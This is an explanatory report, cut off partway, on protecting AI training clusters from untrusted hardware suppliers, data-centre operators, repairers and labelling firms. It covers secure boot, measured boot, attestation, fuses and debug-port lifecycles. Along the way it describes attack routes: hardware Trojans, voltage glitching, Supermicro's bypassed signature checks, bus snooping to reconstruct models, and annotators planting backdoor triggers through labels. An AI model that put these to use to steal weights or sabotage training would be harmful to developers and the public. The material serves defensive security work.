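# Securing AI training hardware against untrusted manufacturers, operators and labelling firms

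## Which outsiders touch a training cluster, and what could they take or change?

Companies train large AI models on clusters, which are halls full of servers. Each server contains accelerators, chips for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Fast links connect the accelerators so that thousands can work on one model for weeks or months. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

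Hardly any AI developer builds its training cluster alone. One company designs the chip and another manufactures it. Others assemble, ship, host and repair the servers, and labelling firms hire people to write or grade the examples the model learns from. Hardware security for AI training deals with how much these outsiders can read or alter, and how engineering can limit this. Engineers call an outsider "untrusted" when the developer has no good way to check its work, even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing.

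### What there is to steal, and what there is to spoil

The most obvious thing to steal from a training cluster is the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, compares the cost of making a model with the cost of running a stolen one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The defender's one natural advantage is the size of the weights. Those of a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) fill terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block.

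Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, describe training methods compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They explain that stolen weights work immediately but provide only one model. A stolen method is useless without computing power, data and engineers, but a thief who has these can apply it to every model they train afterwards. Better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a good method is valuable.

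A training operation also has training code, data, and the secret keys that unlock machines or authenticate software. Some developers have their own chip designs too. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) cited a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design.

The last item on the list is the integrity of the training run, which an outsider can damage but not steal. A run has integrity if the code, data and arithmetic are the ones the developer intended. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, includes integrity among its protection goals, alongside confidentiality and availability. Copying the weights breaks confidentiality, slipping altered examples into the training data breaks integrity, and cutting the power breaks availability.

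Which outsiders to worry about depends on whether the threat is theft or sabotage. A thief has to get something out of the cluster, while a saboteur only has to get something in, and may do it in a factory a year before the cluster exists. RAND's 2024 study covers only theft and leaves out attacks such as poisoned training data. Nevo, its lead author, has since written *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national programme against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. Thiergart argues that sabotage should be taken seriously because a few lost weeks might decide who leads once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, and because a rival who has already caught up has little left to steal but plenty to disrupt. Her argument depends on a forecast of how fast such research would go, and she says she doesn't know how long a victim would have to recover.

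Subtle sabotage could also pass for an ordinary hardware fault. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes "silent data corruption", in which a processor returns a wrong result without raising an error. Many defective chips pass factory tests and do this by accident. An operator who finds a model slightly worse than expected will suspect a defective chip long before they suspect sabotage.

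### Firmware, hashes, signatures and fuses

Four technical ideas come up at almost every step of a server's life.

Firmware is the low-level code inside a component. When someone turns on a server, for example, code stored on a chip on the main board starts the server's memory and finds a disk before Linux or Windows loads. Guo and Tomlinson rank tampering with firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data centre. Malicious firmware runs with high privileges beneath the operating system, so it can bypass many standard security tools, and it can remain after an administrator reinstalls the system and replaces the disk.

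Engineers check whether firmware has changed by computing its hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits. In hexadecimal, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one.

A hash shows that a file is the same as before, but not who approved it. For that the maker adds a digital signature. Here is a toy version of one widely used scheme, RSA. A firm publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Its new firmware has, let's say, the hash 4. To sign it, the firm raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

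$$4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$$

The signature is 16. A chip that receives the firmware computes the hash for itself and then checks the signature with the two public numbers:

$$16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$$

The results match, so the check passes. If someone alters the firmware and its hash becomes 5, the old signature fails. The correct signature would be 14, and computing it by the firm's method requires the secret 7. Anyone can work out the 7 when the numbers are this small, but real RSA keys run to more than 600 digits. Someone who steals a chip maker's secret signing key can make malicious firmware pass as genuine on every machine that relies on that key. The key therefore belongs on the same list as the model's weights, even though it is only a few hundred bytes and the weights take up terabytes.

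A fuse is a bit inside the chip that a pulse of current permanently changes from 0 to 1. For example, a chip might have a row of four fuses that reads 0000. After someone finds a serious flaw in version 0 of the firmware, the maker releases version 1, and the update burns the first fuse. The row now reads 1000, and the start-up check accepts only version 1 or later, so nobody can go back to the flawed version. Makers also use fuses to store keys and to permanently disable factory test functions.

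### One server, from drawing board to scrap

A server starts with the chip designer, which might be a specialist such as Nvidia or a cloud company such as Google or Amazon. The designer knows every test function in the chip and usually holds the key that signs its firmware, so no outsider has more power over the finished machine. But the designer licenses some of its circuits from other firms as ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers and network interfaces, and a hidden function in one of those blocks would go into every chip that includes it.

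The foundry, which for most leading AI chips is Taiwan's TSMC, makes the chip from its complete layout, so it could copy the design or change it. Engineers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan. A Trojan in an accelerator might corrupt a model, plant a hidden behaviour in it or leak information, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories. The review draws these possibilities from earlier research and cites no case of anyone finding a Trojan in a commercial accelerator.

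Next, a packaging plant mounts the silicon beside stacks of fast memory, and a test house powers it up for the first time. Testers have to find out which circuits work, so they connect through debug ports, which can read and control the chip's internal state. The fuses are often burned and the first secret keys loaded at this stage. A dishonest tester could copy the keys or leave a port open.

The assembler then puts the accelerators on boards with ordinary processors, network cards and a management controller, which is a small computer for running the server remotely. The assembler also loads much of the firmware, and could load a different version or solder on an extra part. Freight companies, warehouses and customs offices handle the server next, and any of them may have the crate alone for days. Nevo wants the US government to track components from factory to deployment, including shipping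 routes and handling procedures, because someone could tamper with the components during shipping or handling.

Up to this point, the server has held nothing that belongs to the AI developer, unless the developer designed the chip. The companies involved so far can steal chip designs and factory keys, but to get the weights they would have to tamper with the hardware now and retrieve the weights later, which is hard. Tampering is much better suited to sabotage, because a planted fault doesn't need to send any data back.

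The operator of the data centre may be the developer itself, a cloud provider that rents out whole servers, or a landlord that supplies little more than space and power. An operator in full control decides who enters the room, which firmware the servers run and where their network cables lead, while the model's weights are in the accelerators' memory. Physical access alone can be enough to steal a model. Smith and Ingram cite the Hermes attack, published in 2021, in which researchers reconstructed an entire neural network from unencrypted traffic they recorded on the link between processor and GPU. On shared machines, Guo and Tomlinson note, the next customer may also be able to read remnants of the previous customer's data if the GPU's memory was not properly cleared.

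When something breaks, the operator calls the maker's support staff, who may work from another country. They may ask for logs, a remote login or a copy of memory from the moment of the crash, which can contain whatever the machine was working on. If the fault is physical, a repairer opens the case and replaces the faulty board with one whose history the operator doesn't know. The faulty board often goes back to its maker, where engineers need the same deep access that the test house had.

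At the end of its life, the server goes to a disposal firm. The accelerator's fast memory loses its contents without power, but disks and flash chips keep theirs. Training jobs repeatedly save the weights to storage so that they can restart after a failure, and each saved copy contains all or most of the model. Taking the model from a drive that was neither wiped nor encrypted could be the easiest theft at any stage of the server's life.

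### The firm that touches the data and never the machine

A labelling firm has no access to the server, so it can't take the model's weights. Its workers write sample answers, rank a model's replies or tag images, and the developer trains on the results. A dishonest worker could take the developer's instructions, which reveal some of its methods, and the model's replies, which sometimes come from an unreleased model. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival can train an imitation on them.

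The changes workers can make are a bigger concern. Smith and Ingram describe data preparation as particularly exposed to supply-chain attacks, partly because it depends on human annotators. The crudest method is to flip labels, for instance by marking harmless samples as malicious. A subtler method is to plant a trigger. In a well-known 2017 experiment, a model that otherwise read road signs correctly mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign carried a yellow square. That attack altered both the pictures and the labels, but Smith and Ingram also cite a 2023 result in which researchers planted triggers through labels alone. A labelling firm can therefore sabotage a model without access to the hardware or code, and signatures and fuses do not prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues likewise treat outside data as an input like hardware, since either can carry an attack from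 further up the supply chain.

### Which attacker to plan for

Nobody can defend against all of this at once, so developers need to know roughly whom they are trying to stop. RAND defined five cumulative security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should probably defeat a particular kind of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Among RAND's demands on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Review the reputation of software before using it |
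| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Review the security of vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Hold the supply chain to the developer's own standard of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Audit the source code of hardware and validate it as secure |
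| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use only hardware that the developer makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source |

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. A technician with authorized physical access resembles an insider far more than a hacker, so a developer at SL2 has planned for almost none of the people who handle its servers. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed informally that most frontier laboratories were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching a solid SL3, but that guess is now more than a year old.

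Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at SL5, the top of the scale, as equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5. The scale's upper levels deserve some caution because RAND built them from interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed much more about the feasibility of supply-chain and physical attacks, which matter most when assessing outsiders, than about ordinary hacking.

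### Where the outsiders meet the cluster

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone, where repairers work, holds the accelerators and the networks between them. The data storage zone keeps training data and saved models. Users and administrators log in from outside through the access zone, and outside datasets, which would include a labelling firm's work, also arrive through it. Administrators configure and monitor everything else from the management zone, so a support engineer with a login there can reach many machines without entering the building. Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only this computing environment, and they leave the supply chain and personnel to separate work.

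They also describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in data centres that several customers share. The user wants to keep data private from everyone else. The model's owner wants to protect the weights from theft and tampering. The operator has to make sure that neither of them runs malicious code on its machines. These aims conflict because an operator that inspects a workload closely enough to rule out an attack may see the weights. If it can't inspect the workload, it has to trust the customer. A developer that trains its own model in a rented data centre is both user and owner, so there are only two parties, but the same conflict remains.

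Engineers developed many of the protections against such outsiders for other products, such as games consoles and payment terminals. A console's maker may never see it again after selling it, and the buyer can attack it in private for as long as they like, so the defences have to be inside the case. An accelerator in a data centre has guards, cameras and network logs around it, and chip makers rely on them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. But Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed server can halt a training run of several weeks. Somebody has to open the case, change the part and load the new firmware, preferably within the hour, and that person often works for another company.

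## How does secure boot stop unapproved firmware?

Even with secure boot, a technician who replaces a failed board can write any file to its flash memory, which stores the firmware while the power is off. But the chip will run the file only if the right company has signed it. Each piece of verified code checks the next piece before starting it, and the first check relies on parts of the chip that nobody can rewrite.

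Caliptra is a useful example because its circuits and code are public. It is a root of trust, the small part of a chip on which all later security checks rest. Chip makers build it into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator, where it takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre. The CHIPS Alliance (2024), the open-hardware group that maintains the design, lists AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia as contributors to the specification. Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD has committed to using it in its server chips. Nvidia is not listed as a committed adopter.

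### From read-only code to the operating system

When the power comes on, a chip runs its first instructions from read-only memory (ROM), which the foundry builds into the silicon. No update can change this code, so an attacker can't replace it, but its maker also can't fix any flaws in it. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the ROM of the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip in the Nintendo Switch, and nobody could fix the consoles already sold.

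Caliptra's ROM code receives a firmware file that contains two programs, a table with the hash of each program, and a short header with the hash of that table. The file also brings signatures on the header and the public keys for checking them. The ROM code then goes through these checks:

1. Hash the vendor's list of approved keys and compare the result with a hash in the chip's fuses.
2. Confirm that the key in use is on the list, and that nobody has revoked it by burning another fuse.
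3. Use that key to check the vendor's signature on the header.
4. Hash the table and compare the result with the header, then hash both programs and compare the results with the table.
5. Compare the firmware's security version with a counter in the fuses.

If any check fails, the firmware doesn't start. The fuses hold a hash because a whole key would take up too much room. One type of public key that Caliptra supports, meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, is 20,736 bits long, while the hash is only 384 bits.

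If a dishonest repairer changes one byte in the second program, its hash no longer matches the table. The repairer can correct the table, but then the table's hash no longer matches the header. Correcting the header makes the vendor's signature fail, and only someone with the vendor's secret key can make a new one. If the repairer signs with their own key and adds its public half to the file's key list, the list's hash no longer matches the one in the fuses. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, which specifies the ROM code, the header is the only part of the file that carries a signature. The hashes extend the signature's protection to the rest of the file, so the chip has fewer signatures to check and starts faster.

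The first program then starts the second, and the chain continues through the rest of the chip. How much of the chain Caliptra checks depends on the configuration. In "passive mode", Caliptra verifies only its own firmware. The chip's other firmware has to verify the programs it starts and give Caliptra their hashes to record. Version 2.0 of the specification, released in July 2025, adds a mode in which Caliptra also authorizes the chip's other firmware. A buyer who reads "contains Caliptra" on a data sheet should therefore ask which mode the chip uses.

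On a server's main processor, a similar chain runs from the start-up firmware to the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) and then to the core of Linux or Windows. But a server has many chips, and a check in one does not cover the others. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, a study of hardware for verifying agreements about AI, point out that even a single accelerator usually contains several components from different manufacturers, each with its own firmware. Each of those components needs its own chain.

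### Version counters

A firmware signature stays valid even after someone finds a vulnerability in the firmware, so an attacker can install an old, genuine version and exploit it. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes this attacker as someone who controls how firmware reaches the chip, for example through its flash memory or the server that supplies its start-up files. A repairer or an operator can easily have that control.

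The version counter in the chip's fuses blocks older signed firmware with known security holes. It tracks a security version number in the signed part of the firmware file. This number is separate from the release number, and the vendor should raise it only when a release closes a security hole. Releases 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3 might all have security version 3, for example, so an operator whose servers crash under 8.3 can still go back to 8.1. CHIPS Alliance says that blocking insecure rollbacks while allowing safe ones is critical for the largest data-centre operators. Caliptra's counters have to support a value of at least 64, but fuses are limited, and the specification expects vendors to use the counters sparingly.

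Even after the fixed firmware is installed, the old version will still start until someone burns the fuse. Operators have a reason to wait, because after the burn they can't return to the old version if the new one proves unreliable. Some server makers prefer to handle rollback protection elsewhere on the board, so Caliptra has a fuse that switches its counters off. Someone who secretly burned that fuse would make it possible to start any old version with a valid signature. The Open Compute Project, in which data-centre operators and manufacturers agree on shared designs, requires devices to offer some way of revoking firmware that the maker has already signed.

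### Measured boot

Secure boot makes its decision inside the chip, and the owner doesn't learn which of the approved versions ran. Measured boot keeps a record instead. It blocks nothing, so designers usually combine the two. Before each stage starts, the code that is already running computes the new stage's hash and mixes it into a special register. Software can add to this register but can't set it to a value of its choice. The mixing follows the "extend" rule, in which H is a hash function and ‖ means that one value follows the other:

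$$\text{new value} = H(\text{old value} \,\|\, \text{hash of next stage})$$

A small example shows the effect. Let the hash of a number be its remainder after division by 97, and let each digit of a firmware file stand for a byte. The register starts at 00. Stage 1 is the file 1203, which has the hash 39, so the register becomes H(0039) = 39. Stage 2 is the file 4518, with the hash 56, and H(3956) = 76. Here is the whole start-up, first with genuine firmware and then with one changed digit in stage 2:

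| Stage | Genuine file | Its hash | Register | Altered file | Its hash | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1203 | 39 | 39 | 1203 | 39 | 39 |
| 2 | 4518 | 56 | 76 | 4519 | 57 | 77 |
| 3 | 7764 | 04 | 38 | 7764 | 04 | 41 |

The final values differ even though stage 3 is the same in both cases. The order of the stages also matters. If stages 2 and 3 were swapped, the register would end at 31.

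Stage 1 records the hash of the altered stage 2 before starting it, so the malicious code can't prevent its own hash from being recorded. The register already holds 77 by the time that code runs. The code could still report a false hash for stage 3 to return the register to its expected value. With the toy function this is easy, since 7701 leaves the remainder 38 and a false hash of 01 would therefore work. Finding such a hash isn't practical with SHA-384, the longer relative of SHA-256 that Caliptra uses.

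Caliptra has 32 of these registers. In the first register, the ROM code records the hash of the first program and several settings, including whether the debug port is locked, whether the rollback counters are off, and the hashes of the signing keys. A chip with genuine firmware and an open debug port therefore produces a different value from a locked chip.

The final value doesn't show which stage changed, so the machine also keeps a log of every hash. Anyone can replay the log through the extend rule and check whether the result matches the value in the register. The log can be kept in unprotected storage because a falsified log would produce a different value. Caliptra keeps one record of the firmware running now and another of everything that has run since power-on, which helps with machines that install updates without restarting.

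### Remote attestation

A record inside the machine is of little use if malicious software can misreport it. In remote attestation, the machine proves its register values to a verifier, usually another server belonging to the owner or the customer. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the machine uses a secret key to sign the register values and the nonce together.

In the toy example, the verifier might send the nonce 5512, and a healthy machine would return a signature over 38 and 5512. If a repairer recorded the healthy machine's answer on Monday, altered the firmware, and replayed the recording on Tuesday, the check would fail because the recording contains Monday's nonce. The altered machine could sign a fresh answer, but it would have to sign 41 instead of 38.

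The verifier checks that a chain of certificates, which are signed statements about who holds a key, connects the machine's key to the vendor or the owner. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the register values or logged hashes match a list of reference values. The vendor publishes these values, or the owner records them from machines it has already examined. If any check fails, the verifier might keep the server off the training network or withhold the key to its disks. Attestation doesn't block anything by itself, so an operator gains little from collecting the answers if it ignores the failures.

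In Caliptra, the signing key also depends on the firmware. Each chip gets a unique secret at the factory. The chip derives a first key from that secret, the hash of the first program, and settings such as the debug state. The first program then mixes in the hash of the second program to derive the next key. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key from the genuine version, and the certificate for that key contains the hash of the altered code.

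Attestation depends on a complete record of the code that was loaded. In passive mode, Caliptra's ROM code can store at most eight hashes before Caliptra's own firmware takes over. If a chip maker loads more than eight pieces of code before then, the specification requires the chip to disable attestation until the next full restart. Attestation also depends on an up-to-date reference list. A verifier with an outdated list will reject healthy machines after every update, and an administrator under pressure to restart a training run may be tempted to approve whatever value the machines now report.

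### Google's Titan and Nvidia's GPUs

Titan, a separate chip on the server's main board that Google described publicly in 2017, does the same job. It sits on the connection between the flash memory that holds the start-up firmware and the component that reads that firmware first. Titan checks its own firmware, then holds the rest of the machine in reset while it verifies the start-up firmware's signature. It also gives each server a cryptographic identity, so that Google's other systems can check that the server is a genuine Google machine.

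A separate chip can protect processors that have no root of trust, but its wiring is exposed. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass such a chip by placing a device on its connection to the flash memory. Those wires are much harder to reach inside a processor, which is one argument for building Caliptra into the processor itself. The weakness probably matters less to Google, which runs its own data centres, than to a company that keeps its servers in someone else's building.

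Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100 generation of 2022, have a root of trust on the chip. The GPU starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it records hashes, called measurements, as it starts. A customer's verifier can send the GPU a nonce and receive a signed report of these measurements. The certificates for the key that signs the report lead back to Nvidia, and the verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of its firmware and driver. These checks can expose tampering by a shipper, an operator or a repairer. But because Nvidia designs the chip, signs the firmware, vouches for the report-signing key and sets the reference values, they can't expose tampering by Nvidia or by someone who controls its signing systems.

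Secure boot of the GPU's firmware also does not restrict the software that runs on top of it. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that hold the most sensitive weights to run only authorized, signed code, including the training software. They think Nvidia's Blackwell generation falls short of this because its code verification depends on a protected environment in the server's processor instead of on the accelerator alone. An attacker who breaks that environment could defeat the check without touching the GPU.

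### Why a second signature shuts out more people

If the vendor's signature is the only one required, anyone who can obtain it can install firmware on any customer's machines. That includes a dishonest release engineer, a thief with the signing key and a government that can compel the vendor to sign. Someone who can't get firmware signed can still install any genuine release that the version counter allows, even if the machine's owner has never tested it.

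Caliptra can require the chip's owner to sign firmware as well as the vendor. Once the owner has had a hash of its public keys burned into the chip's fuses, the ROM code starts only firmware that both have signed. A thief who has the vendor's key then needs the owner's key too. The owner's administrators can't install firmware they wrote themselves, because they don't have the vendor's key. A repairer can't load a genuine vendor release that the owner hasn't signed, such as one with extra test functions. An attack through firmware signing therefore requires failures at two organisations, which in most cases will have different staff and systems.

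This protection works only if the owner uses the feature. If the owner's fuses are blank, the ROM code accepts whatever owner key comes with the file, so an attacker can supply their own. Attestation still helps because Caliptra includes the hash of the owner key in its measurements, so a verifier can notice an unfamiliar key. The second signature also adds little protection if the owner automatically signs everything the vendor sends. In a rented data centre, the "owner" is normally the cloud provider, so an AI developer that rents its accelerators cannot veto their firmware unless the provider lets it do so by contract or through attestation.

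The two signatures also have to cover the same code. OpenTitan is another open root-of-trust design. According to its *Secure Boot* documentation, the chip maker's keys verify an early stage of firmware, which then uses the owner's keys to verify the next stage. This gives the owner control over the later software, but a thief with the chip maker's key could sign an early stage that skips the owner's check. In Caliptra, the owner also signs the early code, so the thief would need the owner's signature before any of it could run.

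### Flawed code, stolen keys and physical attacks

The company that signs a piece of firmware may have missed a vulnerability in it. If so, secure boot will still start the firmware, and attestation will report the hash that the verifier expects. Version counters help only after someone has found the vulnerability, fixed it and burned the fuse that blocks the old version.

Stolen signing keys are more dangerous, because the thief can write their own firmware instead of searching for a flaw in existing firmware. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and later published stolen files, including two code-signing certificates with their secret keys. Within days researchers found malware that carried Nvidia's signature. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows could still load drivers signed with them because Microsoft had made an exception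 for old certificates to keep old hardware working.

The case shows that a leading chip designer can lose control of a signing key, and that a stolen key may still work after its expiry date. It is not an example of broken secure boot on an accelerator, because the stolen keys were for Windows software and no public evidence shows that the group obtained the keys that sign Nvidia's GPU firmware.

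A chip with Caliptra can hold hashes for up to four vendor keys of the most common type. If a thief steals one of the keys, the vendor can switch to another and have the stolen key revoked by burning its fuse in each machine. This works only if the spare keys weren't stored with the stolen one, and only on machines that somebody updates. A server in a warehouse, or one whose operator ignores the notice, will continue to accept the stolen key.

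An attacker with the chip on a workbench may not need any key. Petrie and Aarne describe how briefly disturbing the supply voltage while the chip checks a signature can make the check pass when it should fail. CHIPS Alliance assumes that an attacker in the supply chain has practically unlimited time for such attempts, and asks chip makers to build in countermeasures. The attack is much harder on a running server in a guarded data centre than on a board in a repair shop.

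Secure boot can also give a saboteur a simple way to stop a server. If someone corrupts the firmware in flash, the chip will refuse to run it, but the chip also won't start until it receives a good copy. Caliptra can report the failure so that other parts of the machine can begin a recovery. CHIPS Alliance concedes that a physical attacker can easily defeat any recovery mechanism, wherever the designer puts it.

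### Supermicro's faulty signature checks

In the case of Supermicro, a large server maker, the code that checked firmware signatures was wrong; nobody stole a key or broke the mathematics of the signatures. The code was part of the firmware of the server's baseboard management controller (BMC). When an administrator uploads new BMC firmware, the existing firmware is supposed to check its signature before writing it to flash.

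Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of the first flaw credits Alexander Tereshkin, of Nvidia's offensive security research team, with finding a way past this check. Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. That September, Ivanov (2025) reported in *Broken Trust* that his team at the firmware-security company Binarly had bypassed the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro fixed both problems, but Binarly bypassed both fixes. The next patches came out in January 2026. Ivanov (2026) examined them in *Have you patched?* and concluded that they closed off this type of attack.

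The design itself was flawed because the checking code used a table in the uploaded file before verifying that the table was genuine. The table listed which parts of the file the signature covered, so an attacker who changed it could influence what the code checked. The early fixes restricted what the table could contain, but Binarly found tables that met the restrictions and still let altered code through. Caliptra's file also has a table, but its signed header contains the table's hash, and the ROM code verifies the header and the table before using the table to check the programs.

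Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of the two latest flaws lists more than 100 affected boards and modules. It rates both flaws 7.2 out of 10 for severity and says the company knows of no malicious use. An attacker needs high privileges on the BMC to exploit them, so they are more useful to someone who already has administrator access, such as a dishonest contractor, than to an outsider. Such a person could use them to leave behind code that remains after the access ends. Binarly's altered code ran on one of the boards it tested even when the BMC's hardware root-of-trust feature was on.

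Binarly sells tools that detect such flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it gave Supermicro working examples and Supermicro confirmed the findings. Ivanov still had two reservations about the final patches. First, Supermicro hadn't changed its signing keys, so the signatures on the old, vulnerable versions remain valid. Other checks currently prevent a return to those versions, because their internal layout doesn't fit the new rules. Second, in one product family the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the better protected environment where the earlier ones ran, so an attacker who already has full control of the BMC might be able to switch the new checks off.

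## How are debug ports and secret keys protected from the factory?

Secure boot checks firmware before a chip runs it, but it can't do much about someone who pauses the chip after the check and changes the code in memory. A debug port allows this, and every chip leaves the foundry with at least one because nobody could test the chip without it.

A chip also gets its device identity key at the factory. This is the secret it later uses in remote attestation to prove which chip it is. Outsiders therefore handle the chip while its ports are open and its secrets are new. Suppose an AI company orders 10,000 accelerators of its own design and the foundry makes 10,300. Some surplus is normal, since a few chips always fail testing. But suppose all 300 extra chips work, and someone at the foundry wants to sell them as genuine, perhaps after altering them.

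### What an open debug port exposes

Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors, and almost none of them connect directly to an external pin. Testers reach the rest through JTAG and scan testing. JTAG, a standard connection of four or five wires, lets a tester pause a processor inside the chip, read its memory, change a value and then let it continue. Scan testing links the chip's internal storage cells into long chains. The tester shifts a pattern into a chain, runs the circuit for one step, shifts the result out and compares it with what a fault-free chip would produce.

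A thief could use both methods on an accelerator in service to extract the model's weights, the keys to encrypted disks and the chip's own identity key. A saboteur could use them to replace an instruction after secure boot has approved the firmware. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of debug features that let an operator read the unencrypted registers of any customer on the chip. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* warns that an outsider with debug access can take over a chip without its processor detecting it.

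OpenTitan and Caliptra use fuses to record which stage of its life a chip has reached, and this lifecycle state determines which debug ports work. A single fuse that closed every port when testing ends would leave the ports open while chips travel between test sites. It would also block the maker from looking inside a chip that comes back broken, which the maker may want to do.

### From raw chip to scrap

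Caliptra can come with a larger subsystem that includes a lifecycle controller, which its designers took from OpenTitan and extended for data-centre chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) and *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describe the controller's states. The controller has its own small port, which accepts tokens, reports the current state and stays open throughout the chip's life.

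| State | What else a debugger can reach | What moves the chip into this state |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Nothing | Every new chip starts here |
| Test unlocked | Processors and scan chains | A token shared by all chips of the design, and other tokens for later unlocks |
| Test locked | Nothing | A request, without a token |
| Manufacturing | The chip-level port, if the maker allows it, but no scan chains | A token |
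| Production | Nothing, unless someone passes a signed unlock | A token |
| Production end | The same as in production | A token |
| Return | Processors and scan chains | From production, a token and a signal on a physical pin |
| Scrap | Nothing, and no code runs | A signal on a physical pin, without a token |

The test-locked state protects chips in transit. A test house can lock a batch before sending it to the packaging plant, where staff need the next token to unlock it. The controller supports several rounds of locking and unlocking.

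Hardware prevents the factory from burning in the chip's root secret until the chip enters its manufacturing state, when the scan chains are already closed. The people who need the deepest access therefore work on the chip before it holds any secrets worth stealing, though one of them might still find a way to leave something in it that compromises it later.

A chip can't go back to an earlier state because burning a fuse is permanent. In a simplified version with eight fuses, the test state is 11000000, manufacturing is 11110000, production is 11111100 and return is 11111111. Going from production back to manufacturing would require turning two 1s into 0s. If an attacker burns one more fuse on a production chip, the pattern becomes 11111110, which matches no state. OpenTitan treats such patterns as invalid and shuts the chip down as if it were scrap.

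Each lifecycle token is a 128-bit number that works like a password. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the chip stores only a hash of each token, so someone who reads the fuses still can't unlock anything. The controller also counts attempts, including failed ones, and allows only 24 in the chip's lifetime, so the odds of guessing a token are about one in 10³⁷.

The 300 extra accelerators leave the foundry in the raw state. The foundry's copy of the layout contains only the hash of the first token, so a thief who smuggles the chips out can't use them. But the first token is the same for every chip of the design, since a raw chip has no individual data yet. The test house has to know this token, so one dishonest employee there could activate all 300 chips.

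### Opening a chip in service

Caliptra has two ways of opening a locked debug port without changing the lifecycle state. In the manufacturing state, a tester supplies a password, and the chip compares the password's hash with one stored in its fuses. CHIPS Alliance defends this simple method on the grounds that the chip is still in an authorized company's facility. That argument is weak if the designer distrusts the facility, but here too the chip wipes its secrets before the port opens.

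In production, the chip demands a signature. The procedure resembles remote attestation in reverse, because here the chip challenges the person:

1. The technician sets a pin on the chip before the security subsystem starts. Software alone can't do this.
2. The hardware erases the working copies of the chip's root secrets.
3. The technician requests one of up to eight debug levels.
4. The chip returns its identifier and a random 48-byte challenge.
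5. Whoever holds the secret keys for that level signs the challenge, once with a conventional scheme and once with a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers.
6. The chip compares the hash of the public keys with the hash in its fuses for that level, then checks both signatures. If everything matches, it opens the parts that belong to that level.

The chip erases the secrets before checking the signature, so even an impostor's failed attempt wipes them. The copy in the fuses remains, and the chip gets its identity back after a full restart with the port locked. The challenge serves as a nonce, as in attestation, and the identifier ensures that an answer for one accelerator doesn't unlock another.

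The eight levels let a chip maker give a network specialist, for example, access to only the network circuits. But someone has to burn the hashes for these levels while the chip is in the manufacturing state. A dishonest tester who burned the hash of their own key could get into that chip for the rest of its life, so the designer should read these fuses back before accepting a delivery.

Erasing the root secrets doesn't erase the model's weights, which may still be in the accelerator's main memory. Before a debug session, Caliptra clears its own secrets and signals to the rest of the chip that the session is coming, but the accelerator's maker decides whether the chip then clears its main memory.

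Caliptra's measurements show a verifier whether the debug port is locked. According to CHIPS Alliance, its certificates also carry flags for debug access and for a chip that is still unprovisioned or in manufacturing. A chip that no longer has its root secret can't sign with its usual keys.

### Where the secret comes from

In key injection, the oldest method, a machine in the factory generates a random number and burns it into the chip's fuses. This is quick and needs no random number generator on the chip, but whoever runs the machine can keep a copy of the number, and no later test of the chip would reveal this. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by the blockchain research company Flashbots, rejects key injection for this reason.

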